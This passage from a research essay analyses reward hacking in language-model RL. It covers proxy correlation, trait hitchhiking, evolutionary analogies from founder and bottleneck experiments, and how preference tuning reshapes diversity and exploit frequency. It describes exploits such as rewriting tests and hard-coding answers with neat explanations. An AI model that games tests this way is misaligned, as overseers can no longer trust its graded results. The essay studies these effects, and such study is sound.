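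*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as optimizing a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, but ending with a lower true reward than that policy's. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed went with shorter commutes under ordinary driving, but the correlation broke down when RL optimized speed. The paper reports the same pattern in pandemic control, blood-glucose regulation and RLHF. A positive correlation at the start therefore justifies only the first part of training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the effect of a flawed proxy grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, which lets the policy move further from the base policy.

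Within a single step, training on a flawed proxy can still improve a policy more than training on the true reward. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves this for a method that trains a policy to imitate its own successes. To find the proxy's gain as a fraction of the true reward's gain, divide the proxy's relative spread by the true reward's, then multiply by the correlation between their advantages. A proxy with twice the relative spread and a correlation of 0.6 therefore gives 1.2 times the improvement. This helps explain why training on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward early in the experiments of Razin and colleagues.

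### How unrewarded properties change

The grader need not look at a property for training to change it. If stories with a rewarded word also tend to mention rivers, rivers will become more common. For a reward that depends only on whether the word appears, the covariance is

Cov(q, r) = p(1 − p) × (average q with the word − average q without it)

where p is the share of outputs containing the word. A property that is equally common in both groups does not change.

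*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by Prime Intellect, a company that provides RL training, illustrates this with a 1-billion-parameter model that wrote stories about an ancient forest. In each run, the model earned a hidden reward for including a particular word. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than 5 percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points, "seven" by 12, and "river" and "whisper" by 10 each, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Rewarding "copper" changed the frequency of almost none of the tracked words.

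Before training, "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of stories and "copper" in 0.31%, so rarity can't easily explain the contrast. Prime Intellect's explanation is that "copper" fits into an ordinary forest story, for instance as a copper key, whereas "Tuesday" fits better in a specific, adventure-like story than in a fairy tale. By step 100, 47.7% of stories contained "Tuesday". If "iron" rose only because stories with "Tuesday" became more common, "iron" must have been about 42 percentage points more common in those stories than in others. Prime Intellect did not report that difference for the starting policy, so the experiment illustrates the covariance rule but doesn't test it.

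OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar side effect in the company's products. Its models began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often, and OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. The words therefore covaried with the reward, although nobody had meant to encourage them.

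Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt, where this reward did not apply. Under the covariance rule for separate prompts, mentions there would not have changed. The habit probably spread because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts. OpenAI adds that reusing model-written answers in later training may have reinforced it.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to study such side effects more systematically. It first uses GRPO to train a simple policy with a finite set of outputs, varying how common an unrewarded trait is at the start and how strongly it correlates with quality. The change calculated from the Price equation closely tracks the trait's actual level, both in this policy and, using estimates, in small language models. But these calculations add up changes over successive updates, so they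 are more useful for explaining how a trait changed than for showing whether one measurement before training could have predicted it.

### Where the matrix picture fails

The Lande equation predicts one generation at a time, so using it for longer requires assuming that G stays roughly constant or changes predictably. This is most plausible for traits that depend on many genes with small effects, because selection then changes the frequency of each gene slowly. Costa e Silva and colleagues found that G was still similar in mainland and island eucalypts. Under the same random selection, the predicted responses of the two groups differed by an average of 17°. *Adaptive radiation along a deeply conserved genetic line of least resistance* reports much longer persistence in *Anolis* lizards, though it notes that G can evolve. *Does phenotypic plasticity initiate developmental bias?* argues that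 such predictions often hold for only one generation.

A policy's covariances can change much faster. For example, if an exploit starts at 0.16% of outputs and is the only output that earns a reward, its frequency under the replicator rule initially grows by about 0.16 percentage points per unit of time and reaches 50% after 6.4 units. If the variance stayed at its initial value, the frequency would be only 1.2% at that point. But the variance rises about 156-fold as the exploit spreads, then shrinks as it takes over.

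Covariances can also change sign during training. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how a judge model's hidden trait can pass to a policy through the judge's scores. In one run, the alignment between the scores and the trait was negative early on but had reached +0.28 by step 79. Across nine conditions, none of six quantities measured on the starting policy reliably predicted the order of the outcomes, with correlations between −0.19 and +0.27. Nine is a small sample. In a separate comparison of 48 combinations of judges and traits, the sign of a starting measurement matched the average direction of the result. Still, measurements taken before training may not predict well where a long run will end.

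The Lande equation also fits discrete exploits poorly. It suits traits such as body mass, where a population can shift gradually and most individuals stay near the average. Rewriting a test is a different behaviour from solving a puzzle, not a slightly more extreme version of it. If a policy solves half its puzzles and rewrites the test for the other half, its average describes none of its outputs. The covariance rule still works if q is 1 for the exploit and 0 for everything else, but then it is simpler to track how often each behaviour occurs, as Rad and colleagues do with good and bad answers.

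*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how RL will change a model in development, using only measurements from before RL and one learning constant fitted on a single run. Its equation combines how common a behaviour is after supervised fine-tuning with how far its reward exceeds that of the alternatives. Across 318 runs, predicted and actual gains in the components of the reward had a correlation of 0.79, which leaves more than a third of the variation in those gains unexplained. The equation also predicted whether different reward functions would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour.

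## What breeding and evolution experiments show about founders and starting variation

Selection equations treat the variation in the starting population as given, but biologists can change it experimentally. They can found several populations from the same stock, put some through a bottleneck (a sharp, temporary fall in numbers) and then select all of them for the same trait. Starting variation could affect how fast a population responds, which genes contribute to the response and where the population ends up, and the experimental results differ for each.

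### What a small group of founders leaves behind

Most animals carry two copies of each gene, so n founders bring 2n copies from the source population. James (1971), in *The founder effect and response to artificial selection*, calculated how this sampling affects later selection. On average, the founders' offspring keep a fraction

1 − 1/(2n)

of the additive genetic variance, which comes from gene effects that simply add together. The first generation's average response to selection shrinks in the same proportion. The chance that no founder carries a variant with frequency p is

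(1 − p)^(2n)

| Founders | Average additive variance kept | Chance of losing a variant at 10% | Chance of losing a variant at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 66% | 96% |
| 10 | 95% | 12% | 82% |
| 40 | 98.8% | 0.02% | 45% |
| 100 | 99.5% | almost 0 | 13% |

Ten founders keep 95% of the variance on average, but 82% of such groups lack a given variant that had a frequency of 1% in the source population. Both can be true because a rare variant contributes little to the variance, and because the average includes both groups that lost the variant and groups in which it became more common. Selection cannot increase the variant in groups that lack it. In the other 18%, the variant makes up at least one of the founders' 20 gene copies, so its frequency rises from 1% to at least 5%, and selection then increases it about five times as fast as it would have in the source population.

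If preference tuning affected a policy in the same way, it could remove particular rare exploits while leaving reward variance almost intact. But preference tuning does not sample outputs at random, and it can make an exploit extremely unlikely without reducing its probability to zero.

The long-term gain lost by starting with few founders depends on how strong selection is relative to genetic drift, the random change in frequencies that occurs when a limited number of parents breed. When selection on a gene is weak relative to drift, James finds that starting with a group of n founders reduces the total gain by only a fraction 1/(2n). When selection is relatively strong, a useful variant almost always spreads to the whole population if the founders carried it, so the gain depends almost entirely on whether they did. In that case, ten founders achieve on average only 17% of the gain that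 a very large founder group would for a variant with a starting frequency of 1%, but almost all of it for a variant at 50%.

Under strong selection, replicate populations differ most when the number of founders is intermediate. For a variant at 1%, James puts the peak at 34 founders, where about half of groups carry the variant. Replicates differ less at either extreme because nearly all very small groups lack the variant and nearly all very large ones have it. *Divergent evolution peaks under intermediate population bottlenecks during bacterial experimental evolution* reports a similar peak in bacteria exposed to the antibiotic rifampicin. In that experiment, 86% of populations died out under the strongest bottleneck, 48% under the intermediate one and 8% under the weakest. The resemblance to James's result may be a coincidence, because bacteria in such experiments usually adapt through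 new mutations rather than variants already present in the founders.

### How much bottlenecks slow the response

James compared the theory with data from D. E. Robertson, who selected fruit flies for a high number of bristles. Robertson's populations started from 2, 10 or 40 founders and then bred from either 10 or 40 parents in each generation. After 30 generations, the average gains in bristle number were as follows:

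| Founders | 10 parents per generation | 40 parents per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 6.3 |

The number of parents in each generation mattered much more than the number of founders. With 40 parents per generation, populations descended from a single pair gained as much as any others. Founding reduces variation once, whereas a small breeding population loses some in every generation. Alan Robertson had shown in 1960 that, when selection on each gene is weak, the total response is about 2N times the first generation's response, where N is the effective number of parents. James could explain the fly results if most useful variants were common in the source population, but D. E. Robertson had evidence that much of the response came from rare variants, so this explanation is doubtful.

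Mice also respond well to selection in small populations. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* (Castro, Yancoskie and colleagues, 2019) describes two lines that each began with 14 pairs. In every generation, the researchers bred 16 pairs with the longest shinbones relative to body mass. Over 20 generations, shinbones became about 13% longer in both lines, a change of roughly five standard deviations, while a randomly bred control line showed no trend. The number of variable sites in the genome fell by 13% in the selected lines over 17 generations and by a similar amount in the control line, so drift caused nearly all of the loss.

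This duration is not unusual. *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* cites the geneticist Douglas Falconer's estimate that mice and fruit flies can be expected to keep responding to selection for 20 to 30 generations.

The most direct test of a bottleneck found no clear effect. In *Population bottleneck has only marginal effect on fitness evolution and its repeatability*, Bisschop, Blankers and colleagues (2022) bred populations of a nematode worm that reproduces only by mating, using about 500, 50 or 5 founders, with five replicates of each. Every population then began the experiment with 500 worms, so that only its ancestry differed, and spent 15 weeks on a poor food source at a lower temperature. The researchers measured fitness as the number of worms after a week of growth from 500. On average, this number rose by about 15,100 without a bottleneck, 11,400 after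 the moderate one and 11,500 after the strong one. Neither these differences nor the differences in how much the replicates varied were statistically significant.

With only five replicates per treatment, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But James's formula predicts a small effect, since five founders keep 90% of the additive variance on average. The founding females had presumably already mated, so they would have brought their mates' genes too. The result therefore fits a trait that depends on many fairly common variants. It is little evidence of whether a bottleneck would matter for a trait that depends on one rare variant.

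The number of founders a population had is only an indirect guide to the variation it still has. In *Genomic variation predicts adaptive evolutionary responses better than population bottleneck history* (2019), Ørsted, Hoffmann and colleagues kept 120 fruit-fly lines with different histories of inbreeding on a stressful food medium for ten generations. They found that the variation they measured in the genome predicted the lines' responses better than their past bottlenecks did.

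### When a bottleneck releases hidden variation

A bottleneck can sometimes increase additive variance. Suppose a variant of one gene makes a mouse larger if it has one version of a second gene, but smaller if it has the other. While both versions of the second gene are equally common, the variant's effects cancel out on average, so selection for size barely changes its frequency. If a bottleneck leaves only one version of the second gene, the variant has a consistent effect and selection can act on it.

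Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, give a formula for the additive share of genetic variance after a bottleneck, for two genes that interact in this way:

(V_A + 4F × V_AA) / (V_A + V_AA + 3F × V_AA)

V_A is the additive variance before the bottleneck, and V_AA is the variance due to the interaction. F measures the inbreeding that the bottleneck causes and equals 1/(2n) after one generation with n founders. If all the variance initially comes from the interaction, a bottleneck of a single pair (n = 2, F = 0.25) raises the additive share of the variance from zero to 57%.

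That example requires both versions of each gene to be equally common. In a large population without selection, most genes have one common version and one rare one. With such frequencies, Hill and colleagues calculate that 92% of the variance from such an interaction is additive in a population of 1,000 before any bottleneck. A single-pair bottleneck raises this share only to 94% and reduces the total variance. They suspect that bottlenecks have not changed the additive share much in livestock, laboratory animals or humans.

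Bottlenecks usually reduce additive variance, but *Current Applications of Models of Genetic Effects with Interactions Across the Genome* (Álvarez-Castro, 2012) cites experiments in which it increased afterward. It also cites a simulation suggesting that such increases happen only in specific situations and, because inbreeding itself does harm, are unlikely to improve a population's overall ability to adapt.

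A bottleneck need not change which traits vary together, either. *Using inbreeding to test the contribution of non-additive genetic effects* cites a study of fruit-fly wings in which breeding from a single pair of parents for one generation did not, on average, change the shape or orientation of the G matrix. But each matrix was estimated from a small sample, so the study may have missed some changes.

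### The same response through different genes

The two lines of long-legged mice evolved almost identical shinbones, but only partly through the same genes. Castro and colleagues found eight regions of the genome where variants had changed in frequency more than drift and many tiny gene effects could explain. Only two of these regions changed in both lines. Both founder groups carried all eight favoured variants, so the difference can't be due to variants missing at the start. It is probably due to drift during the experiment, because each line had few breeding animals. The two shared regions were under the strongest selection, where drift matters least.

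*How predictable is adaptation from standing genetic variation?* (Schlötterer, 2023) also finds that, across many fruit-fly experiments, traits under selection change predictably but the underlying genes much less so. In one experiment, ten populations descended from Florida flies all became more fertile over 60 generations in a hot environment. The researchers identified 99 blocks of DNA that selection had favoured, but the average block had spread in only about five populations, and just one had spread in all ten. Schlötterer attributes this to redundancy, meaning that the founders had more useful variants than the populations needed, so different combinations could produce the same result.

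The same laboratory also exposed flies from Portugal to the hot regime, and those populations all adapted through the same few strongly selected genomic regions. When descendants of the Portuguese flies adapted to cold instead, the replicates again resembled one another. The repeatability of the genetic response therefore seems to depend more on the founder population than on the type of selection.

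The researchers favor the explanation that useful variants more often lay together on the same stretch of DNA in the Portuguese flies. Selection could then act on their combined effect, which would be large enough to overcome drift. This is uncertain because the Portuguese flies were also somewhat less diverse. But it fits a more extreme experiment, in which ten populations bred from only two inbred lines showed very similar genetic changes after 20 generations at 29°C. Less starting variety can thus make a population's evolution more predictable, provided one knows which variants remain.

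A single founder can also determine which adaptations are available to a population. *Embracing Complexity* (Burke, 2023) reviews experiments with yeast populations bred from several strains. In a population with 18 founding strains, adaptation to various stresses almost always involved DNA from only one of them. In another experiment, researchers selected a population with four founding strains for surviving freezing and thawing. Only one founder, a wild strain from North American soil, carried the version of a DNA region that selection favoured. Without that strain, the population would have had to adapt another way, if it could.

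### Populations with different histories

Different founder populations may also have spent thousands of generations adapting to different conditions. *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution* (Travisano, Mongold and colleagues, 1995) introduced a design that separates the effects of this history from those of later adaptation and chance. Researchers start several replicate populations from each of several different ancestors and let them evolve in the same environment. The average change across all populations measures adaptation. Differences between populations with different ancestors measure the effect of history, and differences between replicates with the same ancestor measure the effect of chance.

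In two experiments with bacteria, Travisano and colleagues found that populations reached similar fitness regardless of their history or later chance events. Cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness, depended more on history and chance. So selection can make populations similar in the trait it acts on while they still differ in other traits.

Flies from different climates gave a similar result, even though they had been evolving apart for much longer. In *Laboratory Selection Quickly Erases Historical Differentiation*, Fragata, Simões and colleagues (2014) founded laboratory populations with 160 to 234 females each from Portugal, France and the Netherlands. The three groups initially differed in fecundity, body size and resistance to starvation. The differences in starvation resistance disappeared by generation 11, mainly because the Dutch flies lost their advantage, and those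 in fecundity disappeared by generation 14. Body size had become very similar by generation 22. The groups changed by different paths, and those that started furthest from the common end point changed fastest.

Genetic differences between these flies lasted longer. Matos, Simões and colleagues (2015) report in *History, chance and selection during phenotypic and genomic experimental evolution* that the three groups still differed after 40 generations in the frequencies of inversions, which are stretches of chromosome in reversed order. They also describe earlier experiments with flies from two nearby Portuguese sites. Those populations adapted at different rates, mostly because of chance sampling during the first generations in the laboratory, although several of their traits later converged.

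The effects of evolutionary history can take longer to fade when selection is weak. In *The roles of history, chance, and natural selection in the evolution of antibiotic resistance*, Santos-Lopez, Marshall and colleagues (2021) applied the design of Travisano and colleagues to *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections. They began with six strains that had evolved resistance to the antibiotic ciprofloxacin in different ways, and grew three populations from each in another antibiotic, ceftazidime. The dose started at half the amount needed to stop each strain's growth and doubled every three days until it reached four times the amount needed.

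After three days, history explained 61.7% of the variation in ceftazidime resistance and selection explained 30.7%. By day 12, history's share fell to 31.4% and selection's rose to 47.8%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a third antibiotic, imipenem, history still explained 33.2% of the variation in imipenem resistance at the end, and 75% of the variation in resistance to ciprofloxacin, which the bacteria no longer encountered. As in the earlier bacterial experiments, the effect of history lasted longest in a trait that was not under direct selection.

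Some populations differ so much at the start that selection does not make them equal even in fitness. In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, Smith, Smith and colleagues (2022) compared two kinds of history in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The differences among four natural strains represented deep history. Three altered versions of each strain, made by adding one known mutation at a time, represented shallow history. All 16 types evolved for 2,000 generations in four environments, with three replicates in each, for a total of 192 populations.

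Fitness rose in every environment, and chance usually had little effect. In two of the four environments, deep history contributed more to final fitness than adaptation did. This was partly because the strains differed in initial fitness, but deep history also significantly affected how much fitness changed in three environments. Only shallow history produced a predictable pattern. Among versions of the same natural strain, those that started out fitter tended to gain less in 15 of 16 comparisons. Starting fitness did not reliably predict improvement across the four natural strains.

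### Sweeps in populations without sex

In sexual species, parents' genes mix in their offspring, so a useful variant can spread without the rest of its original genome. Bacteria normally pass on their genomes as a unit, so when a useful mutation spreads through a population, every other variant in the same genome spreads too, and all competing genomes disappear.

Biologists call the spread of a favoured variant a selective sweep. Burke (2012), in *How does adaptation sweep through the genome?*, distinguishes a hard sweep, in which a single new mutation takes over, from a soft sweep, in which selection favours a variant that already exists on several genetic backgrounds. In an asexual population, standing variation can drive adaptation only until the first complete sweep. Every survivor then descends from the same individual, so further adaptation depends on new mutations.

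Useful variants can also block one another. If two bacteria acquire different beneficial mutations, their descendants cannot combine them by mating, so the two lineages compete. The fitter lineage usually wins, and the other dies out along with its mutation. This competition, called clonal interference, also slows the winner's spread.

Burke describes a 1,000-generation yeast experiment in which one type of mutation gave cells an advantage of either 0.6% or 1.5%. The mutation took over completely only when its advantage was 1.5% and the population was about 100,000 rather than a million. Usually it spread for a while and then lost to a fitter lineage. A variant that would succeed on its own may therefore fail against fitter competitors, and larger populations produce more of these competitors.

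In *The Dynamics of Adaptation to Stress from Standing Genetic Variation and de novo Mutations*, Ament-Velásquez, Gilchrist and colleagues (2022) tracked both existing variation and new mutations in yeast. They crossed two strains to produce populations containing millions of genetic combinations, then let them reproduce asexually for up to 1,000 generations in salt, alcohol or one of two concentrations of lithium acetate. In three of these four environments, most of the improvement came in the first 100 generations, including 76% of it in salt and all of it in the stronger lithium acetate. New mutations rose to high frequency later, and in some populations their spread coincided with sharp changes in the older variation.

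In the stronger lithium acetate, four of the five populations lost all their starting variation very quickly. Yeast cells can have one or two sets of chromosomes, and the cells that took over seem to have had either one set or two identical sets. The researchers suggest that a few unmated cells with a single set may have survived in the founding populations and then outgrown everything else. If so, a rare type included by accident determined the outcome within about 30 generations. In the weaker lithium acetate, only 24% of the total improvement came in the first 100 generations, so starting variation does not always produce a fast early response.

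### Speed, route and end point

Starting variation most clearly affects the speed of adaptation early in selection, before new mutations contribute much. Even then, bottlenecks have often had little effect on the traits in these experiments, because many genes influence each trait and enough useful variation survived. The same bottleneck could delay adaptation indefinitely if the adaptation depended on a single rare variant that no founder carried.

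Starting conditions affect which genetic variants a population adapts through more often than they affect how fast it adapts. Populations are most likely to adapt through the same variants when only a few useful ones exist or when selection on them is strong. For example, Schlötterer describes fruit-fly populations that evolved resistance to a virus through the same two parts of the genome, because few others could provide it. When many variants are useful, genetic drift can cause populations with nearly identical founders to adapt through different ones.

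Populations tend to reach the same end point when selection acts directly on the trait and several routes lead there, but they may not when the trait requires a particular sequence of mutations. In a long-running experiment by Richard Lenski, one population of *E. coli* evolved the ability to feed on citrate. His team revived frozen samples from different times in that population's past and let them evolve again. According to The Scientist's *Evolution loves history*, bacteria from the first 15,000 generations never evolved this ability, but some from later generations did. The later bacteria had probably already acquired mutations that made the final step possible.

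Blount and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that repeated experiments often produce changes in the same genes, though not necessarily the same mutations. But as populations accumulate more genetic differences, selection becomes less able to bring them to the same result.

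## What preference tuning removes from the policy

Preference tuning multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that depends on how much raters like it. An exploit that raters dislike becomes rarer, and one they like may become more common, before any test has rewarded either.

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average preference reward, after subtracting a penalty of β times the policy's KL divergence from the policy before tuning. DPO aims at the same target. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the known solution to this problem:

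new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so differences in reward count for more. Two outputs with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had before tuning. If their rewards differ, that ratio is multiplied by exp(difference/β). The penalty preserves variety. Without it, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, a policy could put all its probability on one top-scoring answer and still be optimal, even if several answers tied for the top score.

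### How a mild preference becomes near-certainty

Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that raters prefer the better of two answers with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their rewards. If 80% of raters prefer one answer, d is ln 4, or about 1.39. With a β of 0.1, d/β is 13.9, so tuning multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the other by e^13.9, or about a million. If the two answers were equally likely before tuning, the preferred one has a probability of 99.9999% afterward.

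Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that, with two possible answers, tuning makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer it. They report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100. If an answer starts at 50%, a 55% preference raises it to 88% at β = 0.1, and a 51% preference raises it to 98% at β = 0.01.

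Some of this sharpening is useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in their preference dataset, and that much of the disagreement is probably random error. Exaggerating the majority's choice then removes noise, as a majority vote would. Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the distortion, but argue that some remains because the target itself is skewed.

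### Two exploits before and after tuning

Suppose a policy can respond to a coding prompt in four ways: an honest solution, exploit A, exploit B, or a failed attempt. Exploit A might be a crudely rewritten test, which raters mildly dislike. Exploit B might be a hard-coded answer with a neat explanation, which they mildly like. The rewards in this hypothetical example are small. Raters would choose an honest solution over a failed attempt 55% of the time, exploit B 52%, and exploit A 45%.

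| Output | Preference reward | Before tuning | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 | After, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | +0.2 | 20% | 65% | 93% | almost 100% |
| Exploit A | −0.2 | 1% | 0.06% | 0.0016% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ % |
| Exploit B | +0.1 | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.00002% |
| Other | 0 | 78.9% | 35% | 7% | 0.0000008% |

At β = 0.1, the four multipliers are e² = 7.39, e⁻² = 0.135, e¹ = 2.72 and 1. Each new probability is the old probability times its multiplier, divided by the sum of these products, 2.27.

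Together, the two exploits fall from 1.1% of outputs to 0.18%, so by that measure tuning has made the policy safer. But B, which was a tenth as common as A before tuning, is now twice as common. If RL then samples 256 answers to such prompts at each step, B will turn up about once every three steps and A about once every seven. Before tuning, A would have turned up two or three times in every step. Tuning has therefore changed which exploit RL is likely to find first, even though the grader is the same.

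Preference tuning also raises reward variance in this case. If the later grader passes honest solutions and both exploits, the pass rate rises from 21% to 65% and the variance from 0.17 to 0.23. Preference tuning can therefore make exploits rarer while giving RL more variation in reward to learn from.

Lower values of β widen the gap in frequency between exploits A and B. At β = 0.05, B is 40 times as common as A. Although raters like B, it is rarer than before tuning because tuning favors honest solutions much more.

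### Raters' taste for the typical

Since outputs with equal rewards keep their old ratio, the formula alone does not explain why tuned models repeat themselves when many answers are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Verbalized Sampling*. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may give conventional answers higher marks than equally good unusual ones. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. They model it by adding α × log(old probability) to the reward, and the optimum becomes

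new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true reward/β)

Any positive α sharpens the distribution. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and an answer that was 10 times as likely as an equally good alternative becomes 100 times as likely.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful when a base model assigned it a higher probability, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. These estimates shouldn't be used directly in the formula, because they come from the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Matching on correctness also doesn't control for other kinds of quality. As *Is the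 Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes, text to which a model assigns low probability is often defective, so some of the apparent bias may be raters correctly preferring better answers.

Even a weak typicality bias would affect which of the two exploits is more probable after tuning. If the rewards in the table leave typicality out and each exploit is a single output, then at β = 0.1 any α above about 0.03 keeps A ahead of B, because A started out more probable. Raters' liking for an exploit and their liking for the familiar can favor different outputs, and developers rarely measure the quantities that determine which preference has the larger effect.

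Many developers now collect preference labels from language models as well as people. If tuning made these models favour predictable text more strongly when judging, each generation of models could make the next generation's output less diverse. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that post-training made models' own writing more predictable but barely changed how much they favoured predictable writing when judging.

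### Which stage of training loses the most

The formula describes preference tuning alone, but a starting policy has usually been through supervised fine-tuning too. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured both in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They used Olmo 3, an open family of models with published checkpoints from every training stage, and compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters. All of them descend from one base model along three lines:

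- Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then went through DPO and RL.
- Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources without reasoning traces, and then also went through DPO and RL.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to RL. It has six versions, which differ in the kind of task rewarded or the length of training.

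Karouzos and colleagues had each model write 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which covered summarization, code, reasoning, instruction following, creative writing and contested questions of value. They removed the models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. They counted distinct word sequences and used a classifier to check whether answers contradicted one another. To measure variety of meaning, they converted the answers into numerical vectors and averaged the distance between pairs. They also used these vectors to compute the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different answers a set contains.

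The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the loss of variety in Think, and preference tuning for very little. Instruct began from the fine-tuned Think model, which had only 38% of the base model's variety, so its own fine-tuning raised variety to 62%. DPO then caused the largest drop in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much variety remained before DPO. After narrow fine-tuning, the preferred and rejected answers both lie close to the model's usual answer, so DPO has little to push apart, whereas after broader fine-tuning it removes the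 less common answers.

The lost variety was mostly in meaning. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 different answers to 1.8 on average, and from 6.9 to about 2.6 in creative writing, while variety of wording stayed stable or increased. In creative writing, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who checked only the wording would have concluded that training made the stories more diverse.

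Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the loss of variety. Making the Think models skip their reasoning lowered accuracy by 8% to 32% on six tasks but did not restore variety.

Preference tuning reduces the variety of a model's answers partly by removing mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, researchers compared the drop in variety among all answers with the drop among correct ones. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained in instruction following, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 38% on one code benchmark but under 10% on another. On grade-school mathematics, the base model got 8 or 9 of its 16 attempts right, with about 1.7 different answers among them. The tuned models got about 15 right, with 1.3 to 1.6 different answers among them.

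This is the most detailed comparison of stages so far, but it covers only one model family at one size. The lines differed in both training data and order of training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of data from the effect of retraining an already narrowed model. It also provides little evidence about rare exploits. An output with a probability of 0.1% would appear in fewer than 2% of 16-answer sets, and the researchers made rare outputs rarer still by sampling at a low temperature and cutting off unlikely tokens. A model could therefore lose two thirds of its average variety and keep a particular exploit, or lose the exploit with no visible change in the average.

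*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), by the same researchers, gives a cleaner comparison for preference tuning alone. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize online posts and then tested it on news articles. Variety of meaning was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning. It fell to 0.21 with PPO, 0.24 with DPO, 0.35 with GRPO and 0.41 with KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. The choice of preference method can therefore matter a great deal, but when the models had also received supervised fine-tuning on news articles, every method ended at 0.30 or 0.31. The fine-tuning data again mattered more than the preference method.

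### Evidence that tuned models keep useful variety

The ranking of models by diversity can reverse when only good answers are counted. Shypula, Li and colleagues wrote 108 open-ended programming prompts for *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025). The prompts specified the input but not what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something, and two programs counted as different if their outputs differed on any input.

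Preference-tuned models were less diverse than models with only supervised fine-tuning by a standard measure of similarity. But they produced more distinct valid programs, with an effect size of 0.77 standard deviations, and the same held in creative writing, where a language model judged quality. Their valid programs were more repetitive, but they wrote so many more of them that the number of distinct ones still rose.

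This matters for reward hacking because an exploit earns no reward if its code crashes. A base model may try many unusual approaches in code that doesn't run, while a tuned model tries fewer but a larger share of them run. Preference tuning could therefore lower the share of outputs that attempt an exploit and raise the share of those attempts that succeed, so propensity has to refer to exploits that work.

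Tuned models may not always be too uniform. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each model, they divided how often two of its answers match by how often two people's answers match, so a ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they compared the structure of the code, the two Gemma models were less varied than human programmers, but the two Qwen models were more varied.

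Because the comparison is with people rather than with the same models before tuning, the Qwen result does not show that tuning preserved those models' variety. It does show that a tuned model may be too narrow on one task and too scattered on another. Further supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved all four models towards the human level of variety, from above and below. On the surveys, every median ratio was within 10% of 1 after about 3,000 examples. This fits Karouzos and colleagues' explanation for the Think models, which is that supervised fine-tuning reproduces the variety of its data, and data from two similar teachers has little variety.

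### Tuning methods that keep more variety

The KL penalty rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely and keeps it close to the old policy. Slocum and colleagues weight these two effects separately, with α for spread and β for closeness, in a method called Soft Preference Learning. The method's optimal policy is the ordinary DPO optimum with each answer's probability raised to the power β/α, then rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. For example, setting α to twice β takes the square root of each probability before rescaling, which makes unlikely answers more probable relative to likely ones.

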